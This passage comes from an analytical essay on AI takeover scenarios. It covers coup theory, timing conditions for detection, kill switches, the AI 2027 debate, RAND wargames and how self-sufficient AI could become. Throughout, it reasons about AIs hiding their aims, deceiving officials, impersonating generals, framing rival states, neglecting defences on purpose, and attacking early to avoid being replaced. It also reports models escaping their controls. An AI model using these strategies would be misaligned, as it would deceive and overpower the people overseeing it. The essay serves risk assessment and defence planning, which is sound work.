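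The auction team also coped better with interference. Bursts of lost messages raised the commander's failure rate by 10 percentage points, false reports from one compromised defender raised it by 12, and short radio range raised it by 18. None of these changed the auction team's rate by more than 5 points. However, a stronger model made a better commander, cutting failures by 30 points when a defender sent false reports. The game was very simple, and it paused while the models ran, which hid any delay a commander would cause in a real fight.

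In another test, the intruders disguised themselves as birds. Even the stronger model mistook them for birds and dropped them from pursuit in about 60% of its decisions. An auction can't correct this kind of error if every bidder makes it. A one-sentence warning about the disguise reduced the figure to between 0 and 25%, so the trick may not work for long against AIs that can still communicate with each other. If people had cut the links between copies, the same trick might work on each one.

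As with measuring progress, the AIs would only need to do better than their opponents. People resisting a takeover would belong to many governments and companies with their own aims, and they could misread orders as badly as Kluck did.

The AIs' advantage would shrink if their aims diverged, which could happen even among exact copies. If each copy wants "this copy" to keep running, each wants a different copy to survive, and one may refuse to sacrifice itself for the rest. Copies that learn different things during a long conflict might also come to want different things. Wei Dai thinks copies could specialise and probably still keep the same values, but nobody has tested this over a long conflict.

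Lin reports that Cursor's agents needed periodic fresh starts because they drifted from their tasks and developed tunnel vision. Drifting from a task is less serious than acquiring new values, but fresh starts might help with both. But a copy that resets to its original state loses what it has learned locally, unless it can first pass that knowledge on. A copy that people had cut off from the others couldn't do this, so it would have to choose between keeping that knowledge and making sure it still wanted what the others wanted.

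## Sudden seizure and prolonged contest

Cutting the links between copies would help only if people discovered the takeover in time. How much warning they got would depend on how the AIs gained control, which could happen in at least three different ways.

In a sudden seizure, the AIs would take a few key points, such as military command systems, and people elsewhere could no longer resist effectively. In a prolonged contest, neither side could win quickly, and the two would fight for months or years, as the British and the Germans did in the air. In a gradual transfer, people would hand one function after another to AIs until people had little influence left, and no AI would need to have planned it. The sudden seizure most resembles a narrow priority project. The prolonged contest would be open-ended, which makes planning hard, and the gradual transfer may not be a project at all.

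### The timing condition

People's ability to adapt would matter only if they could use it before the decisive step, the one after which nothing they did would change the outcome. They would have to detect the attack, attribute it (work out who was behind it) and respond. Call the times these take D, A and R, and let T be the time the attackers need to complete the decisive step. People can affect the outcome only if

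D + A + R < T.

Suppose the attackers need ten days. If people take four days to notice the attack, seven to attribute it and two to respond, they finish three days too late. Noticing it twice as fast would still leave them a day late. But if people can respond usefully without first identifying the attackers, they need only six days and finish four days early.

AIs could get ahead of people by moving fast, which shortens T, or by hiding, which lengthens D. A plot that took ten years would count as sudden if nobody noticed it until the last day. Preparation helps people respond faster. For example, a hospital with its own generator can turn the lights back on before finding out who cut the power. Meeting the condition would only give people a chance, because they could respond in time and still do the wrong thing.

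Detection has already been slow in at least one real case. In 2026 some of OpenAI's models escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), published by the office of US congressman Ted Lieu. That is long enough for a model as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra to break into the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network about six times in a row.

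Companies are trying to shorten the response. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that a powerful AI system runs across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop it. Companies are experimenting with layers of tools that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and shut down the resources they use. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and its system includes an AI guard that monitors other AIs. Automatic shutdown could cut R from days to seconds if the guard is trustworthy.

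### How a coup works

The coup is the best-documented kind of sudden seizure. In his manual *Coup d'État* (2016 edition), Edward Luttwak defines it as the infiltration of "a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to cut the government off from the rest. The plotters start without large army units under their command and cannot count on crowds in the streets, so they rely on the state's own soldiers and officials, who are used to obeying whoever gives orders from the right office.

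A coup is very different from a small war. Luttwak writes that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use their guns much, and that a coup fails totally if it turns into civil war.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* examines the hours in a coup when nobody knows who will win, drawing on interviews with participants that total 300 hours. According to a review on Lawfare, Singh compared three views of coups, which treat them as battles, as elections, or as what game theorists call coordination games. He favoured the third. On this view, most officers care less about which side is stronger or more popular than about which side the other officers will join, because choosing the losing side can be fatal.

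Suppose ten garrison commanders face a coup. All of them want to end up with the winner, and whichever side has at least six of them will win. If each expects the others to stay loyal, all ten stay loyal and the coup fails. With the same number of soldiers and guns, the coup succeeds if each expects the others to join the plotters, because all ten then join.

A successful plotter therefore has to convince the officers that the matter is already settled. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook, which also says he found a strong link between the plotters' rank and their success. In July 2016, plotters in Turkey forced a state television newsreader to announce that the army had taken control. The announcement stopped being believable when President Erdoğan appeared on another channel, through a video call on a presenter's phone. Luttwak also notes that seizing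 "the radio station" is much less useful now that even small countries have a dozen. AIs that could imitate any general's voice might be very good at convincing officers that a takeover was already settled, at least until people learned to distrust every voice they heard.

About half of all coup attempts succeed. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted only illegal and overt attempts by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. An attempt succeeded if the plotters held power for at least seven days. By this rule, the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. After a coup attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, Powell added it to the data immediately but put off coding the outcome for up to a week. Powell and Thyne admit that the seven-day limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it provides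 a simple test of when a coup is complete, which a takeover of the world would lack.

In their data, 227 of 457 coup attempts succeeded, or 49.7%. Singh's list has 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, half of which failed. A later count in *coups and regimes* has 491 attempts since 1950 and a similar success rate, though rates differ between countries. Plotters succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts in Argentina and 9 of 13 in Haiti.

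It would be a mistake to conclude that an AI takeover would have an even chance. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that the success rate says little about how strong the regimes are, because plotters choose when to move. They wait until the prize justifies the risk of hanging. In a simple version of this argument, plotters gain G if they succeed and lose L if they fail, and they move as soon as their chance of success, p, makes the gamble worthwhile:

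p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (G + L).

If plotters would gain as much from success (G) as they would lose from failure (L), they move when their chance of success (p) passes one half, and about half of them succeed, whatever kind of government they attack. An AI might face quite different stakes. If its company was going to replace it next month anyway, it would have little to lose, and with L at a ninth of G, it would move at a 10% chance of success. An AI that was gaining influence every month would have a lot to lose by moving early, and might wait until it was almost certain to win.

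The figures also leave out plots that never became attempts. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* uses broader categories and lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% if they are counted as failures. Powell and Thyne exclude conspiracies because they are hard to verify and governments sometimes invent them as an excuse for repression. Presumably many more went undiscovered.

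### A world with many capitals

Coup plotters use a state's own institutions to seize it, and the world is not one state. A colonel who controls the defence ministry in one country can give orders to that country's army, but not to the army next door. Kirkus Reviews' *COUP D'ETAT by Edward Luttwak* lists a centralised government and substantial freedom from foreign control among Luttwak's conditions for a coup. The world as a whole plainly does not meet the first condition. If a takeover needed successful coups in three great powers, and each had an independent one-in-two chance, all three would succeed only one time in eight. Any failure would also leave a well-armed government that now knew what was happening.

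Expectations also don't spread across borders the way they do within one country's military. A Turkish general may join a coup because other Turkish generals have, but that gives the French navy no reason to surrender. Officers also join a likely winner partly because the winner will need and reward them. Capozza argues that a reputation for savagery helps plotters only up to a point, because a junta can be so feared that it is not worth joining. AIs that people expected to kill everyone would have trouble finding allies this way, so they would need to hide their aims or offer terms that people believed.

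Even inside one country, plotters who seize power may be unable to keep it. Luttwak thought that nothing prevented a coup in Britain, but that its leaders would probably soon lose power, because officials and the public understand where a government's authority comes from and would act to restore a legitimate government.

This protection would weaken if states came to rely on the same few AI models. An AI that ran logistics for several armies and wrote software for several governments would be a "small but critical segment" of each. The three coups would no longer be independent, so the chance of winning all three could be much closer to one in two than to one in eight.

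Merging separate security organisations can make it easier to seize power, as it did in South Korea. The army, navy and air force each had their own security organisation until the United States pressed the South Koreans to merge them to respond better to North Korean commandos. The joint command opened in October 1977. Two years later, after President Park Chung Hee was assassinated, the general in charge of the command, Chun Doo Hwan, used it to seize power. Luttwak thinks Chun could not have done this if the three organisations had still been competing.

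Rulers who fear coups keep their forces apart. Syria, for example, had five rival intelligence services before its civil war. But forces that are not allowed to talk to each other also fight badly together, and Luttwak blames this for several defeats of Arab armies. Quinlivan (1999) examines how protecting a regime against coups reduces its military power. Similarly, using many different AI models in separate systems would make a sudden AI takeover harder, but it could also make people slower to act together in a long fight.

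### Two American operations in 2026

The United States attempted something like each of the first two forms within two months. In January 2026, its forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the leader of Venezuela, in a single quick operation. On 28 February, it joined Israel in a war on Iran. In the war's third month, two economists, Rangel and Bylund (2026), compared the operation and the war in *Hayek Helps Explain the Difficulties of the Iran War*.

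Both operations involved the same military and the same commander-in-chief, so Rangel and Bylund look for the difference in the task. Maduro was one man in a well-defined position, and intelligence services could learn roughly what they needed to know about him. Success in Iran depended on how a whole society would respond. Iranians who opposed their government might rise up, stay quiet or even defend it against foreigners, and the knowledge needed to predict their response was spread among millions of people. The war also kept changing the relevant facts. Rangel and Bylund argue that war planners, who lack the market prices that would soon reveal their mistakes, discover the gap in their knowledge only after the intervention has changed the society.

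This fits the distinction between a seizure and a contest well, but the fit may be weak evidence. Rangel and Bylund were writing after the quick capture and several months into the difficult war, so they knew which results their theory had to explain. The theory could also have explained the opposite results. Iran's leaders held well-defined positions too, so if the Iranian government had collapsed in a week, one could have called it a concentrated target. If Venezuela's army had fought on for months, one could have pointed to the dispersed knowledge in Venezuelan society.

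The aims also differed. American forces could complete their operation by putting Maduro on an aircraft, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over the government. Controlling what Venezuelans did afterwards would have been a much broader task. Iran is also far larger and better armed, so it would be harder to defeat even if Hayek's argument were wrong.

The theory only partly fits older cases, which are a fairer test of it. In 1993, American troops spent weeks hunting for the Somali militia leader Mohamed Farrah Aidid in Mogadishu. They never caught him, and in October they lost 18 soldiers in a raid on his lieutenants. The United States took nearly ten years after the attacks of September 2001 to find Osama bin Laden. A single person is a narrow target only if the attacker knows where that person is, which is the kind of local knowledge Hayek had in mind. The number of targets matters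 less than whether the attacker can get the knowledge it needs before the targets move.

The opening of the Iran war also shows that speed alone does not make an attack decisive. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials cited in press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If the officials are right, the attackers could process targets much faster than they could check whether their information about each one was still accurate.

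### If both sides have AI

AIs might be able to check such things much better than the Pentagon could, but people might have AIs too. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. Its darker ending describes a sudden seizure, with a hidden phase followed by a very short open one. An AI system called Consensus-1 covers the land with factories and solar panels. In 2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers them all at once and sends drones after the survivors.

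Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He wrote that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors.

He estimated how much such measures might slow an airborne disease. Better air could cut transmission to a quarter, telling infected people at once could cut it to a third, and stronger immune defences could divide it by another 1.5. Together these reduce it by a factor of

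4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

A person with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity. Dividing by 18 leaves at most one new infection per case, so the outbreak would stop growing. The factors are rough guesses, and they multiply like this only if the measures don't interfere with each other. Buterin also wanted devices that constantly sequence viruses in the air, so that an infection could not spread worldwide unnoticed. In the timing condition, these devices would shorten D, and filters already in the walls would slow the attack before anyone noticed it.

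He thought a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already held a powerful position, though he did not promise people a clean victory. The earlier formula supports this, because an AI with nine times as much to lose as to gain would need a 90% chance of success before it attacked. The risk of failure would do little to deter an AI that expected its company to delete it.

Buterin listed three conditions for defences of this kind to work:

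1. Local authorities that are not all puppets of the leading AI run physical security.
2. The leading AI cannot hack everyone's defences at once.
3. It does not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He was most hopeful about the second. He expects software makers to use AI to find nearly all the dangerous bugs before they release their code, so that security will eventually favour the defender. For the third, he proposed that each person have a locally run AI that is loyal to them and helps them spot manipulation.

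Kokotajlo (2025), in a discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that in the scenario nobody ever works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though the leading company thinks it has. Its AIs then use their lead to arrange mergers or drive rivals out of business, so the defenders' tools come from the same AIs that are planning the attack. Those AIs could fund many impressive defensive projects and quietly neglect the few that would stop them.

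Tom Davidson doubted that the AIs could do this without giving themselves away. Employees could ask the AI for its 50 best ideas for defence and ask human experts for another 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that it was holding back. Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about what the evidence meant. He said OpenAI can already neglect outsiders' best ideas for limiting its power without anyone taking this as proof of bad intentions. But he had imagined a company whose leaders trusted the AI and where a few junior staff were worried, and he accepted that the outcome would be different if everyone there distrusted it and wanted the defences built.

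Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how long a lead the attackers would need. Kokotajlo thought trustworthy AIs that were six months behind would probably lose. Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine, because an AI would take years to build the physical equipment for a takeover. He seems right if the AI needs new factories and robots, but a takeover through existing computers and weapons would need much less building.

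Several misaligned AIs might not hold each other back. The researcher Lukas Finnveden expected them to cooperate against people and divide the gains. Another commenter pointed out that one of three AIs might do better by siding with people in return for, say, 80% of the future's resources than by splitting them equally with the other two. Thane Ruthenis countered that people could not enforce such a deal or check that the AI meant to keep it.

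Buterin wrote that defence is unrealistic exactly when one actor gets very far ahead, and Kokotajlo agreed that longer timelines would leave more room for defences. They mainly disagree about how likely it is that a trustworthy AI will be close behind the leader when it matters. Kokotajlo also conceded that a real takeover would probably be less clean than his scenario, which he had kept simple partly to save words, and that he could imagine "a messy war". He still thought people would be in a grim position, because the AI would be more skilled and have the stronger position. He was predicting who would win a prolonged contest, which the scenario's ending assumes would not happen.

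### Working out who attacked

People with good defences might still not know whom they were fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran on this problem in 2025. In each, 11 to 14 participants spent two hours playing senior officials advising the US president.

In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had launched the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

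The best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, participants regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted China in an international coalition. If an AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government that starts by mobilising against China will find it very hard to ask for that help a week later. AIs that made their attack look like China's could therefore set their opponents against each other as well as gain time.

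Participants found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have entered, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps remove A from the timing condition. But participants did not know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut them down selectively, since private companies own most of them and many of the robots come from abroad. Some wanted civilians to help destroy machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed.

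The exercises are better evidence of what officials would want than of what would work. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts filled the rest. One run had only one official. The organisers had written the AI's moves in advance, so it never reacted to what the participants decided. Participants could discover that they lacked a plan, but they couldn't learn how well an adaptive opponent would have coped with a plan.

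In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined what a government could do if the second turn were real. He considered three drastic measures: damaging electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the internet worldwide, and releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue AI. He found that none was likely to be reliable and that all could do serious harm. He thought the AI tools were relatively more promising but still highly speculative. He also concluded that countries need to agree on plans before a crisis, since one country acting alone at short notice would probably fail, and that prevention matters most.

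Vermeer considered only measures that the United States could take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect, against an AI that had spread around the world or was about to. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. His pessimism therefore applies mainly to late responses. A response while the AI still depended on a few buildings might work much better, which makes the four days at Hugging Face more worrying than they may seem.

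### Transfer without a plan

People could lose control without an attack, even if they watched constantly for one. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AIs.

Economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Pay for human work makes up about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies have to offer what people want because people earn the money. Governments have some reason to listen to citizens whose work they tax. If AIs did nearly all the work, much less money would reach workers, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies could ignore its citizens more safely.

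No one has to intend this. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and may lose its customers. The rival can then spend some of its profits lobbying against rules that would have protected human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but decide less and less, from a worse one, in which AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford basic needs.

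Whether this counts as an AI takeover depends on what people wanted, since they would have chosen most of the steps but perhaps not the result. It would meet the definition if AIs ended up controlling humanity's future and people could not regain control, even if no AI ever broke a rule.

The knowledge problem would not protect anyone from a gradual transfer of control to AI. Such a transfer works like one of Hayek's spontaneous orders, because each manager who replaces a department with AI acts on local knowledge and no central planner has to know anything. The timing condition hardly helps either. People might have decades and could see every step, but they would have no attacker to identify and no particular day on which to resist. They would also lack a way for any one company or country to stop without losing to the others. However, AIs that remained obedient could help people notice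 the danger and negotiate a common limit, which no earlier technology could do. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that making individual AIs obedient would be enough, and say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

The three forms can also follow one another. A gradual transfer could put AIs in charge of power stations and military supplies, after which a sudden seizure would need very few further steps. A failed seizure can also turn into a prolonged contest. In July 1936, a group of Spanish generals tried to take over their country in a few days. They failed in Madrid and Barcelona but held enough territory to go on fighting, and they won the civil war almost three years later. Because they had planned for a coup, they had to find the aircraft, fuel and money for a war, and much of this support came from Germany and Italy.

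## What a takeover would have to supply

The Spanish generals could get aircraft and fuel from abroad because the German and Italian economies were still working. AIs fighting all of humanity would have no foreign economy to turn to. If people kept working during the contest, the AIs might have to provide very little for themselves. If the fighting stopped people from working, the AIs would have to make and repair everything they used, which would require broad production even though none of it would be for people.

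### What AIs would need to outlive people

The extreme case is Cotra's self-sufficient AI population, which could keep copying itself if every human died. She explains in Planned Obsolescence that the chips, power supply, factories and robots needed for this must already exist. An AI able to run a power station through robots would not qualify while people still ran the power stations, because the robots would not be in place.

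The AIs would first have to keep their hardware powered. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, power lines and data centres, and replace whatever wore out. To make more copies of themselves, the AIs could at first make their code more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same hardware. Once they ran out of ways to do that, they would need more chips. They would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into them with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations. Over a longer period, they would have to find substitutes for materials they had exhausted, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against solar storms. Cotra thinks they would eventually need science far beyond what people know today.

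This economy would be simpler than a human one in some ways, since it would need no shoes, meat or schools. But a chip factory depends on suppliers of chemicals, pumps and lenses, which have suppliers of their own. Somebody would also have to decide whether a tonne of copper should go into robots or transformers, which is a version of Mises's railway problem.

### One missing input

Suppose that making AI servers takes 30 inputs in fixed proportions, so that extra copper can't make up for missing glass. If x₁ is the fraction of the first input that arrives, x₂ the fraction of the second, and so on, then

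output = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, x₃₀.

If 29 inputs arrive in full and one arrives at 10% of the required amount, output is 10% of the full amount. The average input is 97% supplied, so a planner who looked only at the average would think production was going well. Raising the scarce input from 10% to 20% would double output, while more of the other 29 would add nothing.

Germany came close to this situation in 1944. The Allies began bombing its synthetic fuel plants in May, and the plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 tons in September. German factories delivered more fighters that September than in any other month of the war, but the air force lacked the fuel to use them properly.

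An earlier campaign against ball bearings did much less damage. After American bombers hit the factories at Schweinfurt in 1943, the Germans drew on stocks, bought bearings from Sweden, moved production elsewhere and redesigned machines to use fewer bearings. American investigators found after the war that the raids had no measurable effect on essential war production.

AIs could use stockpiles and substitutes too. If they held six months' supply of the scarce input and 10% of the normal amount kept arriving, the stockpile would last 6 ÷ 0.9, or nearly seven months, at full output. If they then found a substitute for half of the missing supply, output would fall to 55% of normal instead of 10%.

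Existing hardware would also keep working after the factories stopped. According to a post by the research group AI Impacts, the chips that run AI last about five to seven years. If they last six years and their ages are evenly spread, AIs that got no new chips would still have half of their original stock after three years. Losing the chip factories would therefore hardly matter in a month-long contest, but losing the grid could matter on the first day, because data centres need electricity constantly. People who resisted would presumably look for inputs, such as aviation fuel, that the AIs could neither store for long nor replace.

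### How soon machines could do the work

In January 2026 Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. That June, Cotra and Lee debated the forecast in the magazine Asterisk. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about self-driving cars, gave such a population less than a 10% chance of existing within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 or 20% chance that it would never exist.

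Lee's main reason was that machines in the physical world spread more slowly than people expect. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. Their maker has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, probably because of repairs, human labour and thin profit margins. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype humanoid robot with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

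He also doubts that anyone is close to the prototype. Robots can dance, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it, and a human hand has far better touch. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful even without better hands.

There are certainly more robots than there were, though the counts conflict. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite an industry report that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the same six months.

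The gap between the two rates matters less than it seems to. At the higher rate, companies would ship about 80,000 robots in a year. If that number doubled every year, total shipments would pass 100 million in a little over ten years. Starting from the lower rate would delay this by less than a year.

How long each robot lasts matters much more. A factory that makes a million robots a year can keep ten million at work if each lasts ten years, but only about 19,000 if each lasts a week, as in one of Lee's examples. Li (2026) takes a similar view in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, writing that the industry has shown it can build humanoid robots at scale, but not yet that they can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify that scale.

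The two also disagreed about knowledge that isn't written down. Lee asked how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories if everyone who worked in them disappeared and only the machines and textbooks remained. He thought it might take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AIs on much of this knowledge, because automating chip production is so profitable. She added that by then AIs may learn well enough to start an unfamiliar job badly and improve by trial and error. Her first point depends on people still being there to teach the AIs.

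Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI population. She and Lee agree that AIs could get by with willing people acting as their bodies well before they could get by without people. These people would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AIs would tell them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but would still take tens of millions of people because the work is so spread out. If the AIs need something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra wants to track the number of people needed as it falls. Once it reaches thousands or hundreds, coerced people or willing helpers could be enough.

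The example with 30 inputs gives Lee some support. He expects machines to do 95 to 99% of many jobs while a person carries the parts over or fixes the machine when it breaks. If nobody did the last 1%, output might fall to nothing instead of to 99%. But he also accepts that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

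AI's recent successes in mathematics and computer security support Cotra's view that the minds will arrive soon. They provide very little evidence about how often a robot's elbow will need replacing, and much of the 40-year gap between the two medians comes from questions like that. Cotra also thinks AIs might skip ordinary robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee suspects that such machines could take decades to develop.

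### Starting again from scrap

AIs might not need a complete industrial economy of their own as soon as they lost the human one. This possibility came up in an argument in the comments on Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a post about superintelligence arriving very suddenly and running on little computing power.

One commenter argued that any attack severe enough to disempower people would also destroy the trade and transport that AIs depend on. In this view, power grids would fail within days, and the AIs would lose all electricity within two weeks. The commenter thought AIs that had not automated the economy first would need at least 300 years to restart robot production.

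Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth drops dead, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip and has a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. Each time the robots scavenge another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from salvaged parts. Houses and data centres would contain hundreds of millions of chips to collect. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years, and Byrnes thought that chips could last for decades if the AI looked after them carefully.

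The AI would eventually have to make new chips, but Byrnes did not think it would have to copy today's supply chain, which companies have designed to be cheap rather than simple. For example, it could draw circuits with electron beams. That method is too slow for most commercial production, but the machines are much easier to build, and an AI with no competitors could fill enormous warehouses with them.

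The commenter had not noticed that the AI in the example was off the grid, and conceded that such an AI could rebuild, though slowly and painfully. But another participant suspected that each robot made from scrap would be a little less precise than the one that built it, while the original robots wore out.

Whether the robots would spread or die out depends on how many working successors each one builds before it breaks. If two robots and their descendants build an average of 1.2 successors each, there will be about 77 robots in the twentieth generation, but at 0.8 there will almost certainly be none. Nobody knows whether the real number would be above or below 1.

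How much computing power each AI needs matters just as much. If one chip can run one AI worker, a data centre with 100,000 chips can run 100,000 workers. Some people think that controlling a robot well in real time would take something like 10,000 chips, in which case the same data centre could run only ten. Byrnes's scenario therefore depends on AI that needs far fewer chips than today's leading models, which run on racks of linked chips. For AIs like today's, the commenter's worry about the grid seems much closer to the truth.

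An AI Impacts post calls killing all humans "suicide" for an AI that still depends on them. Such an AI could first practise running its own supply chain, but people would notice an AI making chips much more easily than one lying about its aims. A reader objected that the post overlooked obvious ways for an AI to reduce these difficulties, and scavenging is a good example. But scavenging would still be risky, and an AI with long-term goals would have little reason to try it if it could get control while people were alive and working.

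### Control and extermination

RAND studied the more extreme outcome in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team did not ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. It would need four things:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
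2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The fourth is on the list because people are so numerous and spread out. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would therefore have to keep hunting for isolated communities after society had collapsed. By then, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down", according to a passage of the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

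The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of such risks, replied that RAND had studied the wrong step. Conquerors rarely kill all their subjects. The German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control in this way could cause extinction later by any method, and would have unlimited time to do it.

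Rotterdam makes the argument look stronger than it is. The Dutch army had already been fighting a much stronger invader for four days, and the calculation leaves out the many soldiers it had lost. The Germans also threatened to bomb other cities, and the Dutch government went on fighting from London with its navy and colonies. But the main point is right, and RAND's fourth requirement is a condition for killing everyone, not for taking control.

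This reply fits Cotra's view that AIs could keep firm control while people did key physical jobs. The takeover would then not need robots in every mine, because miners would keep working, for wages or out of fear. The Observatory assumes that the AIs would stay in control once they had it, but the people running the power stations could still stop the AIs until machines replaced those workers.

### Living off a working economy

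If AIs left the human economy running, it would be an enormous buffer sector that could absorb their shortages. Data centres of every kind used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and AIs preparing a takeover might need only a small part of that. They could order an electrical transformer without knowing how to make one. Hayek admired the market for using knowledge that no planner has, and it would serve AIs as well as it serves any other customer. In the same discussion, Byrnes expected a superintelligence to earn or steal large sums within weeks, use the money to hire and bribe people, and threaten or trick others.

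Suppose an economy produces 100 units of electricity and the AIs need 2. If fighting cuts the supply to 50 and the AIs have absolute priority, they still get their 2 units, while everyone else gets 48 of the 98 they wanted, or about 49%. The AIs could therefore wage quite a destructive war and still have enough electricity. But they would have to enforce their priority, either by paying more than others or by controlling the grid.

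The calculation also treats electricity as a stockpile, when it must be generated continuously. If the engineers have died or fled, the grid may fail altogether, leaving no output to take a share of. Data centres have diesel generators, but they typically hold enough fuel for only a day or two. After that they need tanker drivers, a refinery and somebody to pay them all. An engineered pandemic would remove the people who keep the machines running, even though it left the machines intact.

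An attacker that depends on people would have to defeat them without disabling the economy, so it could not simply use its most destructive weapon. It might imitate a general's voice, lock officials out of a command system or threaten a few cities. These methods all require more knowledge of the particular people involved than releasing a plague would. Relying on the human economy therefore narrows the resources a takeover uses but leaves it with harder methods.

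People could also stop the economy deliberately. They can live for some time without grid power, although many would suffer and some would die, while AIs in a data centre without power could not run at all. This gives people strong leverage while the AIs still depend on that economy, but governments would hesitate to use it because the same power cut would stop hospitals and water pumps.

### What an AI could gain by waiting

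An AI that waited might not have to build its own supply chains, because companies might build them for profit. *The industrial explosion* describes how this could happen in three stages. First, AIs direct human workers, which could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers in factories that can make more robots and factories, and the number of robots doubles about once a year. At that rate, a million robots would become a billion in ten years. The third stage is nanotechnology, which builds things with very small machines.

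Cotra expects chip makers and AI companies to automate as fast as they can once the technology is ready. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. If she is right, the practice runs that AI Impacts expected people to notice would happen openly, as ordinary business. For example, an AI whose owners had already asked it to run a chip factory would not need to test in secret whether it could.

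Waiting is also risky for an AI. A forum post, *One does not simply replace the humans*, points out that even an AI that tricked people into building what it needed would have to control everything from silicon mining to final assembly. That would take a long time, during which other AIs with different goals could appear and people might improve their defences. An AI that its company was about to replace might not wait, even if it still needed millions of human workers and had to hope they would keep working.

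In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that an AI trying to take over soon would take steps towards self-sufficiency, which people could watch for. Unexplained orders for robots, generators or chip-making equipment might be a warning. Watching for such orders would work better against an early attempt than a late one, because they would later be part of everyday trade.

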